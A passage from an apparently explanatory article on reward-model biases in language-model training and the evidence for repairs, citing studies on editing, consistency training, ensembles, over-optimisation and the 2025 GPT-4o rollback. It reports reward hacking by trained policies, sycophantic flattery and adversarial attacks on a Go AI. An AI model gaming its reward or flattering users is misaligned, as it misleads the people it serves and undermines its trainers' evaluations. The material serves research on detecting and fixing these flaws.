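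The consistent order of the groups could also arise without shared opinions. If a reward model's scores are close together, its distribution will be nearly even, and it will seem to match any group whose members are evenly divided. Several reward models like this would match the same groups best, even if their scores reflected none of those groups' opinions. Researchers could check this by computing the order for an imaginary reward model that gives every answer the same score. The seven models also aren't independent, since three come from one developer, and Elle collected most of the data in 2024.

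Elle then described a person in the prompt in three ways to test whether the reward models' preferences would move towards those of that person's group. The effects were small, and most models matched the group better without the description. A reward model may therefore adapt somewhat to an explicit request for a formal answer but hardly at all to a description of the person asking.

### A minimal grid of tasks

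To find out whether a flaw is general, researchers could test every combination of four factors: checkable or open-ended tasks, short or long responses, two languages, and two groups of raters. That makes 16 combinations but only eight sets of reward scores, because the scores stay the same whichever group's judgments they are compared with. The languages should differ greatly in how much text is available, as English and Hindi do, and the two groups should be likely to disagree.

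Here is a partly filled grid for length bias, with invented numbers. Each figure is the share of counterfactual pairs in which the reward model scores the padded version higher.

| Task and response | Language | Reward model | Rater group 1 | Rater group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable, short | English | 64% | 34% | 36% |
| Checkable, long | English | 66% | 31% | 33% |
| Open-ended, short | English | 65% | 62% | 35% |
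| Open-ended, long | English | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Checkable, short | Hindi | 49% | 35% | 34% |
| Checkable, long | Hindi | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Open-ended, short | Hindi | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Open-ended, long | Hindi | not tested | not tested | not tested |

On checkable English tasks, the reward model favours padding by a similar amount for short and long responses, and both groups of raters disagree with it. On short open-ended tasks, it has the same preference, but group 1 shares it. No single score can match both groups' preferences there, so whether favouring padding counts as a flaw depends on which group the reward model is meant to represent. Any claim that it is a flaw has to name that group.

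The 49% for Hindi could mean that the bias is absent, or that the reward model is too inaccurate in Hindi to show a consistent preference. Researchers should check its accuracy on ordinary Hindi pairs and then run an equivalence test. If the model passes both, the claim that it favours padding in every language is false.

Researchers can't fill in the untested rows by adding the effects of language and task, because the two may interact. The most useful row to test next is long, open-ended responses in Hindi. A result near 49% would suggest that the bias disappears in Hindi whatever the task. A result near 65% would mean that the short Hindi questions were the exception. Researchers could then test the two rows in between to learn whether response length or task type made the difference.

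## Trying to repair the flaw

If researchers can repair a flaw even once while keeping the same approach, and the repaired reward model is still competent, the flaw isn't fundamental to that approach. A failed repair shows much less, because a different repair might work.

A successful repair refutes a claim about an approach only if the repaired model still belongs to that approach. Suppose someone claims that every reward model fitted only to human comparisons penalises hedging. If a developer fits a reward model to comparisons and then edits it to remove the penalty, the edited model doesn't refute the claim, because the developer used more than comparisons. It would refute the claim that every reward model that gives each response one score penalises hedging.

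A partial repair also refutes less than a complete one. Cutting a bias from 30 points to 15 refutes the claim that it can't fall below 20, but not the claim that some bias will always remain. Some repairs pass a test on fixed responses but fail when a policy optimises against the reward.

### When failed repairs add up

A series of failed repairs can be good evidence that a flaw is fundamental if the repairs differ from one another and each had a real chance of working. Suppose we initially think a flaw has a 50% chance of being fundamental, and that a serious repair has a 30% chance of fixing any flaw that can be fixed. If five unrelated repairs all fail, the probability that the flaw is fundamental rises to 86%. If the five are versions of one method and succeed or fail together, it rises only to 59%. If they are unrelated but cursory, with a 5% chance each, it rises to 56%.

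Researchers also need to search for the flaw again after each repair, because the repair may cover only the examples they already knew about. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, for example, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers that won more than 97% of games against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player. The attackers played Go badly but lured KataGo into serious blunders, and they could still exploit the core weakness after KataGo had trained against the attack.

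Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tried three defences: training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks and would have looked successful if testing had ended there, but none withstood new attackers trained against the defended program. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the old one, in which KataGo's stones form a ring that the attacker captures.

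The weakness survived changes to both the training and the architecture, which is much better evidence of a deep problem than one failed defence would be. This evidence doesn't prove that no defence can work. Tseng and colleagues point to two gaps that further work might close, in how well defences generalise and how diverse the training is.

### Removing a direction from a trained model

The cheapest repair edits a finished reward model without retraining it. Fein and colleagues collected the hidden representations of examples with a property, such as verbose solutions, and of matching examples without it. They subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1, which gives a direction $p$. The edit then removes whatever part of a hidden representation $h$ lies along that direction:

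$$h_{\text{edited}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

With $\alpha = 1$, it removes that part completely. As an invented example, suppose a hidden representation has only two numbers, one for correctness and one for length, and the output head subtracts half the length number from the correctness number. The two correct solutions below differ by (0, 4), so $p = (0, 1)$.

| Response | Before the edit | Score | After the edit | Score |
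|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, concise | (3, 1) | 2.5 | (3, 0) | 3.0 |
| Correct, verbose | (3, 5) | 0.5 | (3, 0) | 3.0 |
| Incorrect, concise | (2, 1) | 1.5 | (2, 0) | 2.0 |

Before the edit, the incorrect solution outscores the verbose correct one. Afterwards, both correct solutions win.

The method depends on good examples. If the verbose examples had also been more correct than the concise ones, the difference might have been (3, 4), which gives $p = (0.6, 0.8)$. Removing that direction would change the three scores to 1.98, −0.66 and 1.10. The penalty for verbosity would grow from 2.0 to 2.64, and the advantage of being correct would shrink from 1.0 to 0.88.

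The edit worked well for hedging and fairly well for length. The table shows how many percentage points a reward model's accuracy changed when the correct answer was verbose or hedged. An unbiased model would score zero for length.

| Reward model | Verbose, before | Verbose, after | Hedged, before | Hedged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 | −9.4 | +3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | −30.6 | +1.5 |
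| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | −23.1 | −1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | −22.6 | −0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | −27.1 | −0.8 |

The edit barely reduced general accuracy on RewardBench 2. It also seems to have uncovered useful information about certainty. On PlausibleQA, Skywork-Llama-8B originally preferred the unhedged answer 98.8% of the time on questions it got right and 87.2% on questions it got wrong. After the edit, those rates fell to 74.3% and 23.1%, so the model mostly favoured hedging on the questions it got wrong.

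The length repair transferred less well to other tasks. Fein and colleagues built the length direction from mathematics solutions and tested it on RewardBench 2. For the DeBERTa model, the rank correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07. AllenAI-Llama-8B penalised verbose mathematics but already tended to score longer responses higher on RewardBench 2, and the repair raised that correlation from 0.37 to 0.44. Longer responses may deserve higher scores there, but the correction for mathematics evidently also affected scores on other tasks, where the model may not have needed it.

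The edit worked least consistently on position bias. For the DeBERTa model, it cut the standard deviation of mathematics accuracy across answer positions from 27.7 points to 4.3. For Skywork-Llama-8B, multiple-choice results barely changed on any benchmark. When the prompt listed the options in a sentence, the model's gap between first and last position on mathematics fell only from 24.3 points to 19.1.

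### Does resisting this edit make a flaw complex?

Fein and colleagues call length, hedging and position "low-complexity" biases and sycophancy a "high-complexity" one, because the same edit didn't repair sycophancy. They measured agreement with wrong suggestions, and also how often a correct suggestion led the model to get a question right that it would otherwise get wrong.

| Reward model and benchmark | Gives in to wrong suggestion | Rescued by correct suggestion |
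|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B, BigBench | 36.5% to 16.0% | 57.0% to 16.8% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B, MMLU | 23.9% to 22.3% | 43.4% to 38.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, mathematics | 75.6% to 88.7% | 96.3% to 27.6% |

Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement with users is entangled with useful signals. But a successful repair would also be expected to lose some rescues. Rescues are, by definition, questions the reward model gets wrong on its own, so a model that ignored suggestions completely would have none. The edited models still followed wrong suggestions between 11% and 89% of the time, which is better evidence that the repair failed.

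That failure could have simpler causes than complexity. Fein and colleagues set the strength of the edit to $\alpha = 1$ for every bias except the calibration of confidence labels. There, for AllenAI-Llama-8B, the correlation between the confidence label it preferred and its own correctness was 0.27 without an edit, 0.33 with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.10 with $\alpha = 1$. Testing only $\alpha = 1$ would have made a helpful edit look harmful. A weaker edit, or one built from different examples, might also do better on sycophancy.

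The edit is also very limited because it acts on the last hidden representation, just before the output head, and leaves all earlier computation unchanged. If the head is linear, removing a direction there is equivalent to changing the head's weights. Editing an earlier layer or retraining the model could still fix a flaw that survives this edit.

To support their classification, Fein and colleagues trained a classifier to separate two groups of examples by their hidden representations, removed the direction it had used, and trained another. They measured how well each classifier separated the groups by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random example from one group above a random example from the other (0.5 is guessing). For length in AllenAI-Llama-8B, the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.509, so one direction held nearly all the information. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, it fell only from 1.000 to 0.770,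 which suggests the smaller model represents length along several directions.

For sycophancy, even the first classifier did poorly, with AUCs between 0.491 and 0.771. But Fein and colleagues describe it as separating agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with correct ones. That requires telling right answers from wrong ones, which is much harder than telling a long solution from a short one. The low AUCs may therefore reflect how well the reward models can identify correct answers more than how they represent agreement.

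The experiments support the narrower claim that removing one direction from the last layer at full strength doesn't reliably reduce sycophancy. Two results also don't fit the categories. The edit more than halved Skywork-Qwen-8B's sycophancy on BigBench but barely changed Skywork-Llama-8B's supposedly simple position bias.

### Training for consistency

Retraining costs more than editing but can change the whole model. Wu and colleagues, who built reWordBench, trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. Their data contained human ratings instead of preference pairs. For a response $y$ with rating $s$ and paraphrase $\tilde{y}$, the loss is

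$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

with $\alpha = 10$. If the rating is 4.0 and the model gives the response 3.8 and its paraphrase 3.2, the first term is 0.04 and the second is $10 \times 0.36 = 3.6$. Nearly all of the pressure is therefore on making the two scores agree. Wu and colleagues also tried treating the paraphrases as ordinary extra examples with the same rating, which helped less.

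The table shows accuracy on the original RewardBench and on its transformed versions.

| Category | Standard training: original, transformed | Consistency training: original, transformed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6%, 78.3% | 90.5%, 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6%, 54.1% | 66.4%, 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6%, 75.3% | 78.9%, 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6%, 65.9% | 84.9%, 69.1% |

In every category, the consistency-trained model lost less accuracy on transformed inputs than the standard model did, but partly because its accuracy was lower to begin with. On safety, it did worse than the standard model even on transformed inputs. In the other three categories, its accuracy on transformed inputs was 3 to 4 points higher, which is a real gain but leaves most of the problem unsolved.

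Most encouragingly, the training helped with changes it hadn't included. On reasoning, the loss of accuracy under paraphrasing grew slightly, from 4.9 to 5.5 points, while the average loss under the other transformations fell from 21.9 to 16.6. Wu and colleagues used one base model and one dataset, so the size of these effects could differ with others.

### Training on what should and shouldn't matter

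Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, tested a method called Crome on a wider range of reward models. In Crome, a language model lists the qualities that should determine the score, such as accuracy and relevance, then rewrites responses to improve or damage one quality at a time. Training on pairs of original and rewritten responses teaches the reward model to base its scores on those qualities.

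To teach it what doesn't matter, Crome takes two responses and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither response answers it, so the pair counts as a tie. For a score gap $\Delta$, the loss on a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln\sigma(\Delta) + \ln\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two responses' scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. If one response scores higher because it is longer or better formatted, training reduces the difference. Developers don't need to know in advance which spurious features the reward model uses.

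Srivastava and colleagues used three base models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and from each they trained a Bradley-Terry reward model and a model that compares two responses directly. In all six cases, Crome averaged 5 to 17 points higher on RewardBench than standard training. It also beat RRM, an earlier method that enlarges a dataset by recombining its prompts and responses, by 1 to 5.5 points. The gains over RRM came from safety and reasoning. On ordinary chat, Crome did slightly worse than RRM in five of the six cases.

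Crome beat both alternatives on 21 of 23 reWordBench transformations when the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model compared responses directly. Its accuracy was still about 20% lower on the transformed benchmark than on the original, compared with about 22% for RRM. Crome improved the reward models considerably but did not make them robust.

Some of the improvement might come from knowledge that the rewriting model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, passed on through its examples. To address this, Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with the weaker Gemma 3 27B as the rewriter. Crome again had the highest averages, but it won on fewer transformations (18 of 23).

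### Using a reward model to find its own mistakes

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that searches for responses that a particular reward model scores incorrectly. A policy trained to give good responses proposes likely next tokens, and the search tends to choose ones that lower the reward. The result should be a good response with a low score. To find bad responses with high scores, the search uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and favours tokens that raise the reward.

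Pathmanathan and Huang kept the responses that reversed the reward model's ranking, labelled them correctly and trained new models on the enlarged dataset. To test these models, they lengthened responses or capitalised, repeated or misspelled the harmful words in them. The new models were more robust on average, but slightly worse with capitalised words. In the version published a year later, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) reported an average improvement of 35% to 45%.

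The experiments used two safety-related datasets and two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs each, changes this small could be due to chance. But these reward models were wrong on about a third of ordinary pairs, so the results are weak evidence of what a repair could do for a more competent model.

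Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that their models are robust to every change, since no search can generate all possible failures. But with REFORM, researchers can easily follow the Go example by running the same search against the repaired model. If the search finds the same kinds of mistake as before, the repair has mostly covered individual examples, but the original flaw may be gone if it finds only new kinds.

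### Giving less weight to misleading pairs

DynaCF, which reduces the weight of training pairs whose scores change too much when the preferred response is reformatted, adds no new preference labels. Liu and colleagues compute each weight as

$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

where $s$ combines the average change in the score gap with the share of edits that reverse the ranking. A pair with $s = 0.3$ keeps 70% of its weight, and no pair falls below 10%.

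The benefit is mainly on the hard pairs in RM-Bench, where the incorrect response has the more impressive style. Accuracy on these pairs rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the reward model based on Qwen3-4B and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the one based on Qwen3-8B. Guessing would give 50%, so the smaller model went from being misled by style to doing no better than chance. Accuracy on easy pairs hardly changed.

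As with the calibration edit, a small change in the method decided whether reweighting worked. Weights fixed before training reduced overall accuracy, and so did weights computed only once, after a short warm-up, which lowered it by 1.3 points. Updating the weights at intervals raised accuracy by 1.6 to 3.6 points, and updating them continuously worked best. Someone who had tried only fixed weights could have concluded that reweighting doesn't help with shortcuts.

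### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the results. This costs more because developers have to train and run all of them. It can remove errors that only some members make, but not errors they share. In this invented example, five reward models overrate two bad responses:

| Response | Errors of the five models | Average error | Average minus standard deviation |
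|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic | 2.5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Padded | 0.4, 0.45, 0.5, 0.55, 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.43 |

Subtracting the standard deviation penalises responses on which the members disagree. This deals with the off-topic response but does almost nothing about the padded one.

In *Helping or Herding?*, researchers at Google tested how different an ensemble's members need to be. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. The reward models had almost identical accuracy on held-out data, but when picking the best of 16 responses, two models with different pretraining seeds chose different ones more than half the time.

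When single reward models of the largest size picked summaries by best-of-N, their picks beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time on average, as judged by an even larger reward model. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 90% for one whose members differed in pretraining. The judge had been trained on the same preferences as the smaller models and might have shared their errors, but a separate language model also favoured the ensembles.

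The researchers then trained policies with reinforcement learning and found five kinds of reward hacking that the ensembles did not prevent. With a reward for helpfulness, about half of the policy's replies were lists, even though lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and contained longer passages copied from the source. With a reward for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Policies trained with individual members of the ensemble changed in the same ways.

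These shared errors are unlikely to come from one random seed. But all the members had the same architecture, source of pretraining text and preference data, and any of these could have caused the errors. This ensemble's failure doesn't show that one built from unrelated base models and datasets would also fail.

Many later ensembles are less varied because developers want to save computing resources. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several designs, including multiple output heads on one shared language model, low-rank adaptation, and averaging the weights of several reward models into one. In the comparison it cites, ensembles with low-rank adaptation resisted reward hacking better than those with only separate heads. Members built on the same base model can still share errors inherited from it.

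### Larger models and more data

The most expensive repair is to train a larger model or collect much more data. Fein and colleagues report results for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and Skywork-Qwen-8B, which has about 13 times as many parameters. Both models come from the same training pipeline, so they can be compared on each flaw.

| Measure | 0.6 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 69.8% | 85.4% |
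| Agreement with a wrong suggestion | 43% | 24% |
| Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | 30.6 points | 23.1 points |
| Accuracy lost when the correct solution is verbose | 11.8 points | 13.9 points |
| Variation in accuracy between answer positions (average of four benchmarks) | 9.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Average size of correlation with a chatbot's style | 0.12 | 0.09 |

As model size increased, sycophancy and position bias fell by almost half, the hedging penalty fell by only a quarter, and the verbosity penalty didn't shrink. If the verbosity penalty came from training data designed to discourage long responses, as Fein and colleagues suspect, a larger model might learn the same penalty. Resistance to one kind of repair doesn't predict resistance to another. Sycophancy resisted the edit but improved more with size than the hedging penalty, which the edit almost eliminated.

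Whether a larger model helps also depends on the flaw. Liu and colleagues found that, with standard training, going from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-8B raised accuracy on hard RM-Bench pairs by 8.5 points, about as much as DynaCF added to the smaller model. The two runs also used different maximum text lengths, so size may not explain the whole gain. By contrast, Wu and colleagues found similar brittleness in smaller and larger reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, the disagreement between reward models with different pretraining persisted from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

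More data narrowed the gap in inherited values between Llama-based and Gemma-based models. Which examples are added seems to matter more for robustness than how many. REFORM added about 10% to the original datasets and was more robust to the test edits on average than RRM, which made the datasets eight times as large.

Two sizes can't establish a trend, especially given the reversals among Qwen2.5 judges, but they suggest a prediction to test. If sycophancy fell by the same proportion with each 13-fold increase in size, a reward model from this pipeline with about 107 billion parameters would agree with wrong suggestions 13% of the time. That would refute the earlier example of a testable claim, that every publicly released explicit reward model does so at least 20% of the time.

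## Checking that a repair holds when the reward is optimised

Consistency training, Crome and DynaCF all improved accuracy on fixed test sets. These gains alone don't show what a policy would learn from the repaired rewards, because optimisation can move the policy towards kinds of response that were rare or absent in those sets.

### Over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how response quality changes as optimisation against a reward model continues. Using people would have taken too many judgements, so they measured quality with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 preference pairs, trained smaller reward models on those pairs, and then optimised against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first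 and then fell.

For best-of-N, this formula fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}, \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the gain is 0.90 at $N = 16$, peaks at 1.00 near $N = 150$, and falls to 0.66 by $N = 60{,}000$. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of $N$ up to 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the gain followed a similar curve, $d\,(a - b \ln d)$.

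Since the gold score fell, the reward model's errors can't all have been independent, bell-shaped noise added to true quality. If they were, choosing high scores would partly mean choosing high noise, so quality would rise more slowly than the score, but it would never fall. For example, if noise and quality varied equally, each extra point of score would bring half a point of quality.

Larger reward models and more preference pairs each improved the gold score. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. The gold model was a reward model with the same architecture as the others, so the experiments can't show how soon people would notice a decline.

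*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 judges quality. Adding a correction for length did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how the limit on KL divergence should depend on the number of preference pairs. Gao and colleagues had found no equally clean rule for this relationship.

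### What can happen after a repair

Gao and colleagues optimised against fixed rewards, whereas Lamparth and colleagues ask what happens when someone edits a reward to remove one bias. They compare two policies with the same starting point, one optimised against the original reward and the other against the repaired reward. The outcome depends on how the average true reward changes and whether the averages of any other spurious features change, which researchers have to list in advance.

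| True reward | No other listed bias shifts | Another listed bias shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with side effects |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection can happen because the repair was too strong, or because the feature had some real value, as length often does. A weaker repair may solve the problem in the first case but usually not in the second.

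As an invented example of substitution, suppose a reward model's score is the sum of length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations from the starting policy's average. People care only about quality. The repair removes length from the score, leaving confidence plus quality. If the features follow bell curves and the KL penalty has $\beta = 1$, optimisation raises each feature's average by the sum of its correlations with the features in the score, including its correlation of 1 with itself if it is one of them.

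Suppose the starting policy's shorter responses tend to be more confident, with a correlation of −0.5 between length and confidence, and confidence is unrelated to quality. Under the original reward, average confidence rises by $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, because rewarding length favours less confident responses. Removing the length bias doubles this rise to 1, even though the repair doesn't change how much the score depends on confidence.

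The table shows what the same repair does with five different starting policies.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Rise in confidence, original and repaired | Rise in quality, original and repaired | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.5, 1.0 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5, 1.0 | 0.5, 1.0 | Success with side effects |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5, 1.0 | 1.25, 1.0 | Harmful substitution |
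| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.5, 1.0 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 1.0 | No effect |

In every row, the repair lowers average length by the same amount, so checking only length would suggest five successes.

### Why no fixed test can always tell these outcomes apart

All five rows have the same reward model, repair and definition of quality, and differ only in the starting policy. If the audit distribution comes from somewhere other than the starting policy, any score computed on it will be identical in all five rows. Knowing the true quality of every response in the audit set wouldn't help, because that is also the same in every row.

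This is essentially how Lamparth and colleagues prove their theorem, which covers ranking accuracy, win rates, accuracy adjusted for style, and any combination of such scores. They use two positively correlated biases, so the untargeted bias falls after the repair. Their definition of substitution includes shifts in either direction. The example above uses a negative correlation, which is more worrying, and the proof works equally well for it.

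The theorem proves that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common. A test score could still predict the outcome for most of the reward models and policies that developers use. The theorem also requires the audit responses to come from a source other than the starting policy. If they do come from the starting policy, evaluators who know $\beta$ can estimate what the optimised policy would do by weighting each response in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$. The estimate becomes unreliable when the optimised policy favours responses that the starting policy rarely produces, because a sample will contain few of them.

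The companion result, that measurements on the optimised policies are enough to identify the outcome, follows almost directly from the definitions. In practice, researchers have to replace true reward with something they can measure, such as accuracy, and they can miss a shift in any bias that isn't on their list.

The audit distribution can also affect the repair. In one simulation, the reward depended partly on the square of the targeted feature, so the estimated bias depended on the audit responses. Moving the feature's average in those responses from 0 to −1.5 changed the estimated bias from 1.0 to −1.4. The outcome of the repair changed from harmful substitution to success with side effects.

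### A length penalty that made a policy less accurate

To look for substitution in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points for every hundred tokens. They ran each penalty setting with four random seeds.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
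|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than an incorrect one | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) didn't change, so anyone who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the penalty worked. Sycophancy didn't change significantly either. Training without the penalty left confidence and open-question accuracy at the original model's level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes in both.

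These results meet the definition of harmful substitution, but the mechanism is less certain. Shorter responses have less room for both reasoning and hedging, so the loss of accuracy may have little to do with the rise in confidence. The penalty may also have been stronger than needed to correct the bias. Lamparth and colleagues chose its size instead of estimating it from the reward model's bias. Fein and colleagues tested the same reward model, under the name Skywork-Llama-8B, and found only a slight preference for longer responses to open-ended requests. The experiment used one policy and one reward model, so it shows that substitution can happen in ordinary training but not how often it does.

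Substitution requires related biases, and there is evidence that some are related. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts whose authors had been judged at fault by other users. After controlling for the model and the prompt, responses that endorsed the author were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, so a length penalty could favour endorsement. When the researchers asked the models for a simple verdict instead, they found no reliable link between length and taking the author's side.

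### Two published repairs, tested again

Lamparth and colleagues also used best-of-N to re-test two published repairs on five reward models. Fein and colleagues' method removes a direction from the hidden representation. Huang and colleagues' 2025 calibration method estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend.

On a set of open-ended requests called AlpacaEval, the calibration looked very successful. It reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But that figure pools responses to different prompts, whereas best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt. An invented example shows why this matters:

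| Prompt | Length in words | Original score | Score after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| A | 200 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| B | 500 | 3.00 | 0.65 |
| B | 600 | 3.00 | 0.18 |

The original reward model has no length bias within either prompt. Scores rise by about 0.47 per hundred words across all four responses because prompt B has longer responses and higher scores. Subtracting that trend reduces the overall correlation between length and score to zero, but it also gives the shorter response the higher score on both prompts.

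Something similar happened in the re-test. On AlpacaEval, the four newer reward models all ended up favouring shorter responses to the same prompt, and for three of them this bias was larger than the original one. On school mathematics, all five ended up favouring longer responses. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval fell in two cases and rose in two, and accuracy on mathematics fell by 3.6 points in one. Fein and colleagues' method did better, improving results for four of the five reward models.

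Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on repairing reward biases. None reported enough evidence to show that a repair succeeded without side effects. In five, including the two repairs above, quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 measured an improvement in the optimised policy but did not report what happened to a stated list of other biases. The remaining 13 did not measure the optimised policy's quality. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence, even though a length penalty is likely to discourage hedging. Few of these repairs can yet serve as evidence that a flaw is fixable under optimisation, although the survey doesn't show that they failed.

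### Good test scores and poor training results

Benchmarks can also be poor guides to which reward model will train the best policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) compared reward models' benchmark scores with their performance in two uses of the reward. The benchmark worked well for best-of-16, where its scores across 113 reward models had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected responses.

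They also trained policies with 17 of the reward models. Every run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open chat model that averaged 54.1 on their tasks before this training. The table shows five of the runs.

| Base model of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
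| Tulu | Tulu | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tulu | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The last two columns cover different sets of tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column. The Llama-based reward model had the best scores on the benchmark and in best-of-16, but training with it barely improved the policy. A Tulu-based reward model that scored 23 points lower on the benchmark produced a much better policy. Results were also worse when the reward model's training data didn't match the prompts used in reinforcement learning.

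Llama Instruct and Tulu were both built on Llama 3.1 8B, so a difference in later training alone was enough to cause a mismatch. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, and three other benchmarks showed the same pattern. The benchmark still identified very bad reward models, but reward models that matched the policy and scored from about 50 to 69 all produced policies of similar quality.

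These runs compared different reward models rather than original and repaired versions of one. But they show that a reward model's usefulness can depend heavily on the starting policy, which is what the theorem relies on. The mismatched reward models also did well in best-of-16, which suggests that best-of-N can't fully replace reinforcement learning when checking a repair.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found weaker correlations between how reward models rank on benchmarks and how they rank in later use. For its own benchmark, the rank correlation was 0.26 with best-of-N and 0.37 with reinforcement learning. For two alternative benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. The exact values suggest that the comparison involved only six reward models, in which case none of these correlations would be distinguishable from zero.

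### How to check a repair

Lamparth and colleagues turn their results into recommendations for anyone who claims to have repaired a reward model. Combined with the evidence from Gao and colleagues and from Malik and colleagues, they suggest this procedure:

1. Optimise against both the original and the repaired reward, starting from at least two policies of different lineages. Include a short run of reinforcement learning if possible, as well as best-of-N.
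2. Compare the policies at several strengths of optimisation, since a repair that helps at $N = 16$ may not help at $N = 1{,}000$.
3. Measure quality without using the reward model, for example by accuracy on open questions.
4. Track at least length, confidence and sycophancy, whichever of them the repair targets.
5. Report the scale of the rewards before and after the repair.
6. If quality falls, try weaker versions of the repair to find out whether it was simply too strong.

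A change in the scale of the rewards can look like a repair. Suppose two responses are equally likely at the start and their rewards differ by 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, optimisation makes the higher-reward response $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. If a repair halves every reward, the ratio falls to about 2.7. The policy will then show less of every bias, even though the reward model ranks responses as before. To rule this out, researchers can rescale the repaired rewards to match the original ones and run the comparison again.

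Researchers also have to decide how small a shift in the other biases must be to count as no change. By default, Lamparth and colleagues ignore any shift within the margin of error, but an equivalence test would give better evidence that those biases did not change.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. Its tests had missed that a change to the rewards made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions.

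OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes GPT-4o's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said more simply that the update focused too much on short-term feedback.

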